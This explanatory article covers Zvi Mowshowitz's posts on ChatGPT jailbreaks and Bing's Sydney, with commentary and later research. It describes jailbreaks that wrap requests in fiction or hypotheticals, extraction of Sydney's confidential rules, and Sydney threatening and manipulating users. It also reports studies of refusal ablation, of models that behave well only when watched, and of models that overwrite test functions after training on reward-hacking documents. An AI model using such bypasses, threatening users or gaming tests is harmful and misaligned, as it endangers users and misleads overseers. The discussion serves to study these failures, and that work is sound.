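# Zvi Mowshowitz on ChatGPT and Bing's Sydney, December 2022 to February 2023

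## The writer, the two chatbots and the posts

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, deals mainly with new developments in artificial intelligence. Until February 2023, readers knew him mostly for a weekly post on Covid, which he kept up for three years. In the winter of 2022–23, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about ten weeks later Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Mowshowitz responded with a handful of posts arguing that the companies' methods for making a chatbot behave would keep failing. He was fairly cheerful about AI's effect on jobs, but he expected a much more capable AI to kill everyone by default.

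Mowshowitz has a mathematics degree from Columbia and made his name playing Magic: The Gathering, a collectible card game with a professional circuit. He won the Pro Tour event in Tokyo in 2001, earned more than $140,000 in prizes over his career, and was elected to the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. He has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street and for the gambling industry in Las Vegas, and he co-founded and ran MetaMed, a medical research analysis firm that shut down in 2015.

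Mowshowitz belongs to the rationalist community, a loose, largely online network of people who try to reason better and who worried about AI long before most of the public did. He published his posts on his own blog, which he ran on both WordPress and Substack, with a copy on LessWrong, the community's main forum. The LessWrong copy could be out of date. *AI #1* (2023) was the first of his weekly AI roundups, which collect events and other people's comments, with his judgement on each. While he was still correcting it, he added a note to the LessWrong version, directing readers to Substack for the latest text and promising to import it again later.

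Votes give some idea of his standing on LessWrong. His Covid post of 15 December 2022 received 32 points and seven comments (LessWrong, 2022). The next one, a week later, received 30 points, while Katja Grace's essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", posted the same day, received 564. He also wrote about his other interests, and a long piece on the card game Marvel Snap received 11 points that same week. Votes are a poor measure of how much people relied on him, though. Under *Covid 2/23/23* (2023), his last weekly pandemic post, one reader called the series their best source of Covid information, and another said it had been practically their only news of any kind.

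### How the two chatbots worked

Each product is built on a language model, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout an enormous quantity of writing. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

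A model in this raw state is trained to continue text, not to answer anyone. Given a question, it may well write five more, because the web is full of lists of questions. Companies have two main ways of turning it into something that converses. One is fine-tuning, which uses the same learning method to train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as dialogues in which one party asks and the other helps.

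The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the loop Mowshowitz describes near the end of *AI #1*, the model produces outputs, people judge each one good or bad, the model changes slightly in response, and the process repeats until the raters like enough of what they see. He doesn't mention that developers usually first train a second model on the raters' choices to predict what score a person would give, because people are too slow to judge every output in a long training run. Developers then adjust the language model to raise that predicted score, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

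In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI #1*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen calls fine-tuning really easy for anyone who has working training code, and RLHF a nightmare of settings and instabilities. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples, whereas RLHF gives it a reward to pursue, and Gwern expected the two methods to produce different behaviour. Safety training is the use of either method to make a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets the model to answer anyway.

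OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after training it with both methods. That evening a Twitter user, goodside (2022), posted a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld* that ChatGPT had written, in which Jerry has to learn bubble sort, a textbook procedure for sorting a list. As the post spread, goodside regretted not labelling it "Seinfeld sans jokes". The scene's style and coherence were impressive, given that the request included no sample scene.

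ChatGPT relied on its training data, which did not cover the previous year's events. Microsoft's chatbot, announced on 7 February 2023, did not have that limit. Willison (2023), in *Wednesday, 15th February 2023*, described it as a search interface with a chatbot that could run searches and summarise the results, as well as write the poems and jokes people knew from ChatGPT. The software runs a query and adds the results to the text from which the model generates its reply. Anything strangers have put on the web can therefore become part of the model's input during a conversation.

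Microsoft built the chatbot on an OpenAI model that it called more powerful than ChatGPT's. Its internal code name was Sydney. Users discovered the name within days and used it for the chatbot's erratic persona, which was sometimes hostile and sometimes lovesick. Microsoft moved people up the waiting list for access if they made Bing their default search engine and Edge their default browser.

### The posts

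*AI #1* opens by listing five earlier posts on AI. The last and oldest is a commentary from June 2022 on Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Yudkowsky is the founder of LessWrong and its best-known pessimist about AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Mowshowitz uses the term for any AI able to transform the world. Yudkowsky's list gives reasons why AGI would be lethal by default and why attempts at alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want) are likely to fail. In *AI #1* Mowshowitz still recommends the list as the advanced explanation of the dangers, calling it "Great stuff, but not easy to parse".

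Mowshowitz held his view of the ultimate danger from AI months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbots cannot have persuaded him of it. He treated them as illustrations of the danger and as a chance to get other people to look at it.

Mowshowitz published *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* at the start of December 2022. It gathers the tricks users found for getting past ChatGPT's refusals in its first hours. He invented none of them, and wrote that he collected them because nobody else seemed to have done so.

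*Next Level Seinfeld*, a very short post published on 19 December, describes an evening at the Beacon Theater in New York. Mowshowitz found Jerry Seinfeld's live show unsurprising and mildly amusing, and he went home wondering which generation of OpenAI's GPT models could have produced it. The opening act in particular felt to him like standard jokes that a model had put together to fit the performer. He thought the current model, "GPT-3.5 or so", could not have done that, GPT-4 might if someone tried out its bits and kept the winners, and GPT-5 should manage it comfortably. He rated the opener 4.25 and Seinfeld 5, below his peak. He wrote that he had seen 6s and worried that he might never have seen a 7.

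It is mostly a joke, but it contains a forecast that passable stand-up material was one or two model generations away. The forecast is loose because he never says what would count as a match, and his readers disagreed about what the scale measured. One thought it measured novelty more than quality, so a hilarious imitation of an existing comedian would need a lower GPT number than a new style of comedy that was only fairly good. Another objected that much of Seinfeld's humour is in the delivery, which a script can't supply, and the reply was that comedians would end up performing lines written by AI. A third had already asked ChatGPT for a *Seinfeld* episode about an IQ test and thought it as good as the real ones. If that reader was right, the sitcom's writing rated about a 3.5, while Mowshowitz gave Seinfeld himself a 5.

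Two posts from January 2023 complete the list. "Escape Velocity From Bullshit Jobs" is about AI and pointless work, and "Movie Review: Megan" is about *M3GAN*, a horror film with a robot doll. He published *AI #1* on 21 February, two weeks after Microsoft's announcement.

### The first roundup and the last Covid post

*AI #1* is more than 100,000 characters long, much of it quoted from other people. Its table of contents has twenty headings. The first ones cover Sydney's strangest conversations and Microsoft's response, the middle ones cover search, share prices and jobs, and one near the end is titled "Basics of AI Wiping Out All Value in the Universe, Take 1". Mowshowitz tells readers to skip around.

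Before any of this he sets out nine "points of order". In the first, he says he wants people with no knowledge of LessWrong or its concepts to be able to follow. He leaves out nearly everything technical, partly because he was "not so up to speed on that kind of thing", and nearly everything older than a week. He warns that he will sometimes state his views without defending them. "I am an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else", he writes in *AI #1*, adding that people who knew more would surely correct some of it, and that he had to work quickly and so had little chance to collect their notes first.

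A reader of the LessWrong copy pointed out that a request Mowshowitz had described as a translation from Russian involved Ukrainian, and the Substack text now mentions the Ukrainian in a parenthesis. This mistake does little harm to his argument. A more serious limit on the post as evidence is that he had not yet been able to try Bing's chatbot himself. He worked from published transcripts and screenshots, many of them from a collection on LessWrong by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts there as Evhub. He deferred to Gwern on how Microsoft had made the chatbot. His own contribution was selection and judgement, and the transcripts are a better source for what Sydney did, as he more or less admits.

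It is doubtful that Mowshowitz reached newcomers. One Substack commenter, who had followed his Covid writing, compared him with Katelyn Jetelina, who writes the newsletter *Your Local Epidemiologist*. The commenter thought Jetelina had changed minds by often giving up detail and precision for readability, and that AI needed someone similar. Mowshowitz's essays, the commenter said, were too hard to pass on to friends, who would stop listening. On LessWrong, readers argued over whether delaying AGI would cause more deaths than it prevented. A new member of the product team at Anthropic, an AI company Mowshowitz had just criticised for hiring such a team, thanked him there for the post and offered to talk.

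The AI roundup took its format from Mowshowitz's Covid posts, which also went through the week's news under headings, linking to a study or a thread and giving a verdict in a line or two, often a rude one. The Covid posts were much shorter, at nine or ten minutes' reading in December 2022 by LessWrong's estimate. Unlike the AI roundup, they also included a prediction of the next week's US cases and deaths, which Mowshowitz later printed beside the result. In *Covid 2/16/23* (2023), he reported 225,000 cases against a forecast of 220,000, and 2,823 deaths against 2,750. The following week, in *Covid 2/23/23*, his forecast of 210,000 cases was exactly right, but deaths fell by 15% rather than the 7% he expected. He attributed most of that error to forgetting the Presidents' Day holiday.

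*AI #1* has no such scorecard. On timing, he says that AGI "could arrive remarkably soon. It also might not." He expects it later than most people who share his fears and much sooner than people who pay no attention, but he gives no year or probability. This is partly because nobody publishes a weekly count of progress toward AGI. Still, regular readers of the Covid posts could see every week how far to trust him, while in the first AI roundup they had to rely on his stated confidence.

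Mowshowitz explained the change of subject as it happened. In *Covid 2/2/23* (2023), he was already asking when his weekly Covid posts would stop making sense. He had planned to quit when he ran out of content, but there was always more, which didn't mean it was worth writing up. He had not decided when to stop. Two weeks later, in *Covid 2/16/23*, his open browser tabs were all about Bing. He had half-joked about switching to weekly AI posts, and everyone who replied took the idea seriously and liked it.

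On 23 February, two days after the first roundup, Mowshowitz wrote in *Covid 2/23/23* that he would stop looking for Covid news and write about it only if something cleared a much higher bar. One reason was that he had nothing to report that week that would help anyone, which he had hoped for every week. He compared this to an opponent failing to show up at a Magic tournament, which a judge at old tournaments used to tell players was "your best possible situation". The other reason was the possibility of AI destroying all value in the universe, which he called "Not my desired first pick". One reader urged him to keep some weekly post going, and another answered that his talents would do more good elsewhere.

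He kept publishing weekly AI roundups. They were numbered in sequence, and #72 appeared on 11 July 2024, so he had missed hardly a week. In 2026 he still writes mainly about new developments in AI on the same blog.

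## The ChatGPT jailbreak post and the dispute over safety training

Nearly all the tricks in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* place a forbidden request inside fiction or a role the model is asked to play. Mowshowitz noted that not every attempt worked, and that OpenAI already seemed to be adding safeguards. Before long, a LessWrong reader who copied the prompts word for word found that they no longer worked. A later reviewer on the site thought the post had been useful at the time but saw no reason for anyone to return to it.

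Mowshowitz wrote that the lesson of the jailbreak examples was the "full futility of this type of approach". He argued that if a system has a capability, people will find a way to use it, and that "No amount of output tuning will take that capability away." His argument takes up only a few sentences, and people still debate it.

He claims that safety training teaches the model to refuse but leaves it able to do what it refuses to do, and that somebody will therefore always get at that ability. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A capability can stay in a model but become so difficult to reach that hardly anyone bothers, and a company can put barriers around a model that have nothing to do with its training.

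One LessWrong reader agreed that it is hard to train a model never to use an ability it has, but asked what goal the approach was futile for. It had failed by the evening of the release if OpenAI wanted to guarantee that nobody could extract dangerous instructions, but it may have worked well enough if the aim was to keep ordinary users from accidentally getting ugly output.

### The patches hypothesis

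In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested why training might leave a capability in place. To predict much of the internet's text, a model has to learn a general and complicated ability, and other parts of its processing may come to depend on it. Fine-tuning then penalises the model for using that ability in certain cases. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, could remove the ability or add a small rule against using it in those cases. The rule is much simpler to learn, so gradient descent will probably find it first.

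Yudkowsky added that momentum, a feature of common training algorithms that pushes each adjustment in the direction of recent ones, might also protect the old ability. This is doubtful because momentum usually fades within tens of steps, but the rest of the hypothesis does not depend on it. He admitted that he could not check any of this because nobody understood the inside of a neural network in enough detail, and said nobody would until the world ended.

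If he was right, jailbreaks are to be expected. Developers train the model to refuse a plain question, but a user can still ask for a poem on the same subject. One commenter suggested that writing the poem may not use the part of the model that was patched.

Another commenter accepted the idea but was puzzled that patches worked so much worse in ChatGPT than in people. People also learn to avoid subjects without losing the ability to think about them, presumably by adding some kind of internal censor. The commenter guessed that almost anything humans have written helps to teach the ability, while examples of what to censor are scarce. To illustrate the gap, someone else noted that OpenAI had used about 20,000 human comparisons for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, against some 300 billion tokens of text for GPT-3. A third reader doubted that people are any better,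 saying that they are horrible at keeping secrets and don't face anything like the rapid attacks that users were making on ChatGPT.

Later research mostly supports Yudkowsky. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. Under "mismatched generalization", safety training does not carry over to some areas where the model has abilities, which is close to what Yudkowsky described. Under "competing objectives", a request creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful or follow instructions and its training to refuse. That conflict could arise even if the refusal rule covered every subject, so patches are at most part of the explanation.

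In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) examined 13 openly available chat models and found that refusal depended on a single direction in the numbers each model computes between input and output. When they erased that direction, the models largely stopped refusing, and their other abilities hardly changed. This is what one would expect if refusal were a small addition that left the underlying capability intact. The study also suggests that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether anyone would ever check.

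### What raters reward

Mowshowitz made his point more broadly in *AI #1*, writing that nobody understands what is inside language models and that attempts to control them, or to have them hide what they can do from users, "have a way of not working out". The blogger Scott Alexander had made a more detailed case against RLHF in December 2022, also in response to the ChatGPT jailbreaks. He began with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, in which case the rate would keep falling but never reach zero.

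He also thought that RLHF could do harm even when it worked. Raters presumably wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and sometimes no answer is all three. When ChatGPT didn't know something, it made up an answer that sounded helpful. When asked about the average heights of men and women, it gave what Alexander called an inoffensive lie. Penalising one of these faults could push the model towards another.

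Alexander's last objection was that a future AI which understood its situation could behave well while people were watching and then do as it liked. He considered ChatGPT far too dumb to do this, so the jailbreaks are not evidence for or against the objection. They do support his narrower complaint that a leading company had worked hard to control its product and failed.

### Whether OpenAI was surprised

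Mowshowitz introduced his examples with a comment from Yudkowsky, who blamed the failure on the people testing the model. Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI probably thought it was trying hard, but that it had nobody who was "really creative about breaking stuff", let alone as creative as the whole internet.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that this showed a really poor understanding of what was going on. OpenAI had warned when it released ChatGPT that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions". The attacks weren't hard to find, and the commenter was fairly sure that OpenAI's staff knew about them and had released the model anyway.

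The commenter thought this was reasonable. The forbidden information was easy to find with a search engine, so the model added little danger. If users had to go out of their way to get offensive output, OpenAI would avoid most of the embarrassment. A public failure would also give researchers a clear problem to work on, and competitors a chance to show they could do better. If the release was a mistake, it was because of the hype it created and because it sped up AI development.

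This commenter believed that AI companies were on course to run a large risk of catastrophe. The commenter worried that if Yudkowsky guessed wrong about what OpenAI's staff knew, it would give them a reason to ignore his other warnings.

Yudkowsky replied by asking for proof. People who have seen an outcome can easily convince themselves that they expected it, so he wanted companies to write down their predictions before a release, in enough detail that a milder result would have counted as a pleasant surprise. He also suggested that OpenAI could have published hashes of the four best attacks it knew of. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone who later sees it check that it produces the same code. Once Twitter users had found the attacks, OpenAI could have released its own descriptions to show that it had already known about them.

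Yudkowsky's one piece of evidence that OpenAI had been surprised was that ChatGPT kept denying abilities it turned out to have when asked a little differently. He took this to mean that its trainers thought the denials were mostly true. The reply was that there was almost no chance of this, because OpenAI's researchers knew that their training could not remove the abilities. More likely, people had written a few sample answers in which the model said it couldn't browse the internet, and the model had extended the pattern to things it could do. In one commenter's test, it said about 80% of the time that it couldn't generate random numbers, which OpenAI is unlikely to have taught it to say. Yudkowsky conceded that OpenAI had probably not trained the model's replies in such detail.

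If the reply is right, OpenAI's researchers already agreed with Mowshowitz that the capability stays in the model.

The most useful evidence came from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study of red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. After 324 crowd workers tried to provoke harmful responses from models of several sizes, the paper found that models trained with RLHF became harder to break as they got larger. A LessWrong commenter who had browsed the published attempts found even the most successful attacks on the best RLHF model rather boring compared with what internet users had done to ChatGPT. The commenter concluded that a careful company's internal testing would not, by default, find what the public finds within a day.

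A commenter replied that, according to the same paper, Anthropic's own staff had found in informal testing that role-play got past the training, although the crowd workers' data contained no such attacks. The commenter concluded that people inside a company could find this weakness and that the harder problem was to build a model without it, but still thought outside testing was useful for learning how bad the worst attacks could be.

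The Anthropic paper supports those who thought OpenAI already knew about this kind of attack, since it would be odd if OpenAI had missed something a competitor had described in print. It is much less clear whether OpenAI expected so many variations so quickly.

The same disagreement came up under *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a critique of the company's published research plan. Its author had written that the launch seemed not to have gone as OpenAI expected, and a commenter asked how anyone knew. The only evidence given was Yudkowsky's remark. The commenter thought OpenAI might have wanted the jailbreaks as training data, since ChatGPT sometimes marked a question in red as illegitimate but answered it anyway, and had a button for reporting mistakes. OpenAI had also been quick to use the data it collected. The author agreed that Yudkowsky's remark was weak evidence, but thought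 the evidence for a deliberate plan was even weaker, and pointed out that OpenAI could easily settle the question.

### How far safeguards have hardened

OpenAI responded to the jailbreaks by training against them. Willison (2023) quoted an account of the method, called adversarial training, in which one chatbot writes text meant to make another break its rules. Developers add the successful attacks to the second chatbot's training data, hoping it will learn to ignore them. If Yudkowsky's hypothesis is right, this adds more patches where attackers have already looked. It can still help a good deal, because attackers tend to look in similar places.

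Mowshowitz thought safety training was helping. In *AI #1*, he described a cycle in which users found a trick, OpenAI quickly patched that style of request, and users looked for another. He wrote that jailbreaking got harder over time and the rules got more restrictive. In February 2023, OpenAI admitted, "Sometimes the fine-tuning process falls short of our intent" (Fortune, 2023).

Several people expected a partial fix. One commenter thought making a model resistant enough to jailbreaks for practical purposes would be easier than stopping it from making things up, and hoped nobody would then conclude that much smarter models would be as easy to align. Alexander guessed that OpenAI might reach the usual standard of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives can break it" and everyone else grudgingly uses the product as intended.

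By 2025 Alexander's guess looked about right. Anthropic had built Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check the main model's input and output and can stop a reply partway through. Willison described a two-month test in which participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get a protected version of Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic reported that nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, though the prototype also refused too many harmless requests.

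Anthropic then made a less strict version. In its automated tests, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against the model alone. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for about a week in February 2025, four participants got through every stage.

Constitutional Classifiers leave the model's knowledge intact but make it much harder to reach. They differ from the "output tuning" that Mowshowitz dismissed because they work from outside the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found the same pattern in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined, but for questions about biological weapons, the expert time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That would have stopped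 most of the people who were breaking ChatGPT for fun in December 2022, though it won't stop a determined group.

Some capabilities are hard to guard because harmful and legitimate requests for them look alike. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post warned that a model that refused to discuss drug ingredients or explosives would be useless to police officers, crime writers and chemistry students. The same difficulty came up in software security in June 2026, in a dispute over whether certain prompts had bypassed a model's guardrails. Willison (2026) quoted the argument that these were ordinary defensive requests, and that the capability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in, so developers would not want to remove the capability even if they knew how.

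Later research offers more hope that training can produce more than patches. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Yudkowsky's hypothesis would predict something like this. But training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising someone is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

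These experiments measured how a model behaves when it faces a choice itself, not how much a determined user can get out of it, so they don't refute Mowshowitz's claim about jailbreaks. They do count against a broader reading of his post, that safety training can only cover the cases its developers thought of.

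## Why Bing's Sydney misbehaved

Users had to work to get bad output from ChatGPT, but Bing's chatbot threatened and insulted people who had done little more than ask it a question or contradict it.

The first example in *AI #1* is Marvin von Hagen, who had posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter. When he asked it about himself, it found his tweets through a web search and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that its rules were more important than not harming him. Another user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film wasn't out yet. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, at first treated this as just another factual error. The chatbot also suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and said, "You have not been a good user."

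The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*. Mowshowitz gave it the heading "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". Roose asked about the chatbot's shadow self, Carl Jung's term for the side of the personality that a person hides. The chatbot began listing destructive acts, but a stock refusal then replaced the list. Roose asked what might hypothetically satisfy the shadow self, and the chatbot gave him the list. When its replies turned hostile, he switched to easy questions, assured it that he was its friend and asked it for a secret. It said that it loved him, and it kept insisting that he did not love his wife.

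Mowshowitz thought Roose's approach was exactly how reporters get information out of people. He considered the chatbot's answer about its shadow self very good. When Roose asked for the names of junior staff on the project, the chatbot praised Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, whose first names are plainly the stock names of textbook examples. Mowshowitz wrote, "You love to see it, perfect, no notes".

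That reading fits Roose's transcript better than it fits some others. When an Associated Press reporter asked the chatbot to explain its hostility, it compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a 1990s murder. One LessWrong user said it became suspicious when asked an innocent question about pictures made of keyboard characters. Another thought people were provoking a hostility the chatbot already had, since the same prompts would not get similar replies from ChatGPT.

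### Microsoft's restrictions

Microsoft first blamed long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, it wrote that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering. It also noticed that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person asking.

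A few days later, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and fifty per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. The company said most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. It also restricted what the chatbot could say about itself.

Mowshowitz called that last restriction the "Fun Police", but thought it would not make the product less useful. He expected the five-turn limit to prevent the strangest exchanges, but also to annoy anyone doing real research, who would keep losing the context and have to start again. He suspected that the daily limit was partly meant to save money. On some days he would have wanted more than fifty messages, and he said he would go back to Google for the rest.

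Mowshowitz would not have minded the outbursts much as a user, because he could restart the chat. He was more critical of Microsoft's testing. He acknowledged that no group of hired testers could match the whole internet, but thought Microsoft could have done far better.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who ran Bing, said on Twitter that the session limit was the fastest fix, not the best one. Microsoft gradually relaxed the limit but was still capping turns in April, when its *The new Bing* (2023) called the problem "conversational drift". The same document describes classifiers that flag harmful text and can withhold a reply. Something of this kind presumably deleted the list of crimes in Roose's chat but not the declaration of love.

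### Gwern's explanation

Mowshowitz thought the account Gwern had posted on LessWrong was probably right. In Gwern's account, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to release a chatbot before Google did. ChatGPT had been out for about two and a half months, and Gwern reasoned that nobody could build the data and software for RLHF and fit the result into a search engine in that time, and that OpenAI, as a wary ally, would not have handed over its own data and software. Microsoft's engineers would therefore have taken whatever raw model OpenAI gave them and fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, some of them left over from Microsoft's older chatbots.

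Gwern guessed from indirect evidence that the raw model was an early GPT-4. Microsoft had described it as more powerful, and it replied faster than ChatGPT's model and repeated itself the way GPT-3 does before fine-tuning.

A model made like this has learned to continue dialogues but hasn't been pushed towards one safe manner, so it can still imitate anyone whose writing was in its training data. The most likely next line is polite and helpful in a polite conversation, but hostile in one that looks like an online quarrel.

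Once the model gives one strange reply, another becomes more likely, because the first is now part of the text it has to continue. Fine-tuning on good conversations gives the model little training in recovering from bad ones. RLHF penalises the model's own bad replies, so the model can learn to return to normal, as Gwern thought ChatGPT did.

An invented example shows why the length of a chat matters so much. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of going wrong at each turn and then stays wrong until the session ends. A five-turn chat would contain 0.3 bad replies on average, and a fifty-turn chat about 19. If the model always recovered at the next turn, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Ending the session early, which Gwern called a crude hack, therefore removes most of the bad replies without improving the model.

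### How the guesses held up

Gwern was right that Sydney was based on GPT-4, but was not always confident of it. After an anonymous tip that the model was something else, Gwern suggested assuming it was a GPT-3 model with a lot of extra training. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and GeekWire reported that Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi said Bing's users had been trying "an early version" of it for five weeks.

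Microsoft also had more time to test the technology than the story of a rushed release suggests. It had been experimenting with GPT-4 since late summer 2022, and with a chatbot called Sydney for much longer. A spokesperson told the Verge that tests in India, on earlier models, began in late 2020. Still, OpenAI did warn Microsoft early in 2023 against releasing the model without more training, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gwern quoted. Jacob Roach of Digital Trends thought events had proved the warning right.

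On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to the ones Roose got. If the forum replies are real, the hostility came before the race with Google, and the race can explain only why nobody fixed it. Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this type, which seems inconsistent with the forum post.

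It isn't certain which model the Indian users were talking to. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. If these users were talking to GPT-4, the resemblance would be less surprising.

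Gwern's claim that Microsoft used no RLHF is still unsettled, although a note added to the comment calls it confirmed. In Microsoft's launch presentation, Sarah Bird, who led its responsible-AI engineering, talked about fine-tuning, classifiers and simulated conversations but didn't mention RLHF. In March 2023 Parakhin said that Bing's new choice of chat styles used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern took this as a sign that RLHF was new to the product, but Parakhin's statement fits just as well with Microsoft having used RLHF from the start.

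In December 2023, *The New Yorker* published an article by Charles Duhigg, based largely on Microsoft sources, which described hundreds of workers comparing pairs of replies from Microsoft's GPT-4 and identified the method as RLHF. Gwern suspected that this work came after the Sydney episode and that the article had mixed up the order of events, but admitted that Microsoft might instead have used RLHF so badly that nobody could tell. OpenAI's warning doesn't settle which is right, because "more training" could mean several things.

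Gwern seems to have been wrong on a smaller point, proposing that fine-tuning had built Sydney's instructions into the model and that the rules users extracted were mostly made up. Another commenter had extracted the same text many times and saw it change when Microsoft updated Bing, as one would expect if real instructions were supplied with each request. Microsoft's April document describes such instructions. Gwern conceded that the leaks weren't entirely fake, but still thought them too unreliable to use.

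The explanation that has held up best is that the model continued whatever tone it met. Microsoft said nearly the same in its first-week post. Parakhin wrote, "Someone is arguing, most likely it will continue", but he also blamed a fault in how the software labelled speakers, which he said made the model mix up who had said what in long chats.

### Hostile text and hostile aims

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to treating the transcripts as misalignment. He argued that a model can output a sentence about planning to kill someone without any planning going on inside it, and without even being aware of the rules it claims to be defending. In his view, better evidence would be text that harms someone, or that the model has optimised to cause harm. He described most of the examples as a dramatic show of misalignment with little real harm.

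Mowshowitz introduced this by writing that Wentworth "points out" that the examples are likely not misalignment, and he made similar arguments elsewhere in the post. Gwern had cited an Anthropic paper as showing that larger models seek power and self-preservation more. Mowshowitz looked at the paper and noted that larger models more often *express* such desires, which is very different from acting on them or wanting anything. He also thought people shouldn't take a model's account of its feelings too seriously when they had just asked for it.

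Hubinger used "misaligned" in a different sense in his collection of transcripts, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). He was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, since many of its failures were new or worse compared with ChatGPT. He explained in the comments that he had chosen examples where the model did what its makers presumably did not want. Wentworth accepted that as a meaning of misalignment, but wished Hubinger had picked examples that were harder to misread.

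On that definition Hubinger is clearly right, since no company wants its search engine to threaten customers. The two can still both be right, because one was describing Microsoft's control over its product and the other was denying that the product had murderous plans.

The discussion under Hubinger's post contains better objections to Wentworth. One commenter would have bet fairly strongly against any real threatening intent, but knew of no principled way to tell hallucination from planning and thought Wentworth too confident. Others pointed out that the distinction matters less once software acts on what a model writes. If a program turns a model's written plan into a robot's movements, a plan to kill someone is dangerous even if the model is only playing a villain. A second model could read the plans and block the bad ones, but that would roughly double the computation needed and might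 fail against more capable models.

Someone also proposed a test in which a user would claim that reading a certain actor's name would drive them to suicide, then provoke the chatbot and see whether it used the name. Another commenter tried this in about five conversations. The chatbot usually sounded annoyed and ended the chat, but it never gave the name. Wentworth would have predicted this result, though so few conversations prove little, and Microsoft had already begun changing the product.

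Hubinger worried more about what he called the "scary hypothesis", that failures of this sort are harder to train out of bigger models. If Gwern is right that Microsoft skipped RLHF, Sydney is no evidence that RLHF stops working as models grow, as one commenter noted with some relief. Sydney would also be weak evidence for Mowshowitz's claim that attempts to control these models tend to fail, because Microsoft would hardly have tried.

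### Reading its own press

Bing's chatbot could search for news about itself. Mowshowitz thought these reports probably worked as a kind of memory, so that the model would read about its outbursts and conclude, "oh so I am supposed to act crazy, then."

This can happen in two ways. The quicker one needs no training. A user asks about Sydney, the software fetches articles quoting Sydney's worst lines, and the model continues a text that now describes a vindictive chatbot by that name. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft explains how Bing AI Chat uses ChatGPT and Search with Prometheus* (2023) describes an article published at 5:08 p.m. that appeared in the chatbot's answers by about 6:30. Von Hagen's exchange seems to have worked like this, since the model's input included his tweets when it called him a threat. But the loop can't have started the behaviour if the Indian complaint is genuine,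 because there was no press coverage for the chatbot to find in November 2022.

The slow way is through later models, which developers train on text from the web. Gwern wrote that Sydney was now as real to a language model as President Biden or the Easter Bunny, and that Microsoft could not undo this by cleaning up its own data. About a year and a half later, Gwern reported that people had met Sydney-like characters in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. These reports are anecdotes, and users who know about Sydney may well steer a model towards her.

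In January 2025 a group at Anthropic that included Hubinger published a test of the general idea, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. The group generated one set of documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and another describing it as not prone, with no demonstrations in either. Models trained on the first set became more sycophantic and more deceptive in their reasoning, and occasionally tried to overwrite the test functions in coding tasks. Ordinary post-training removed the most severe behaviour, but some milder effects could survive it.

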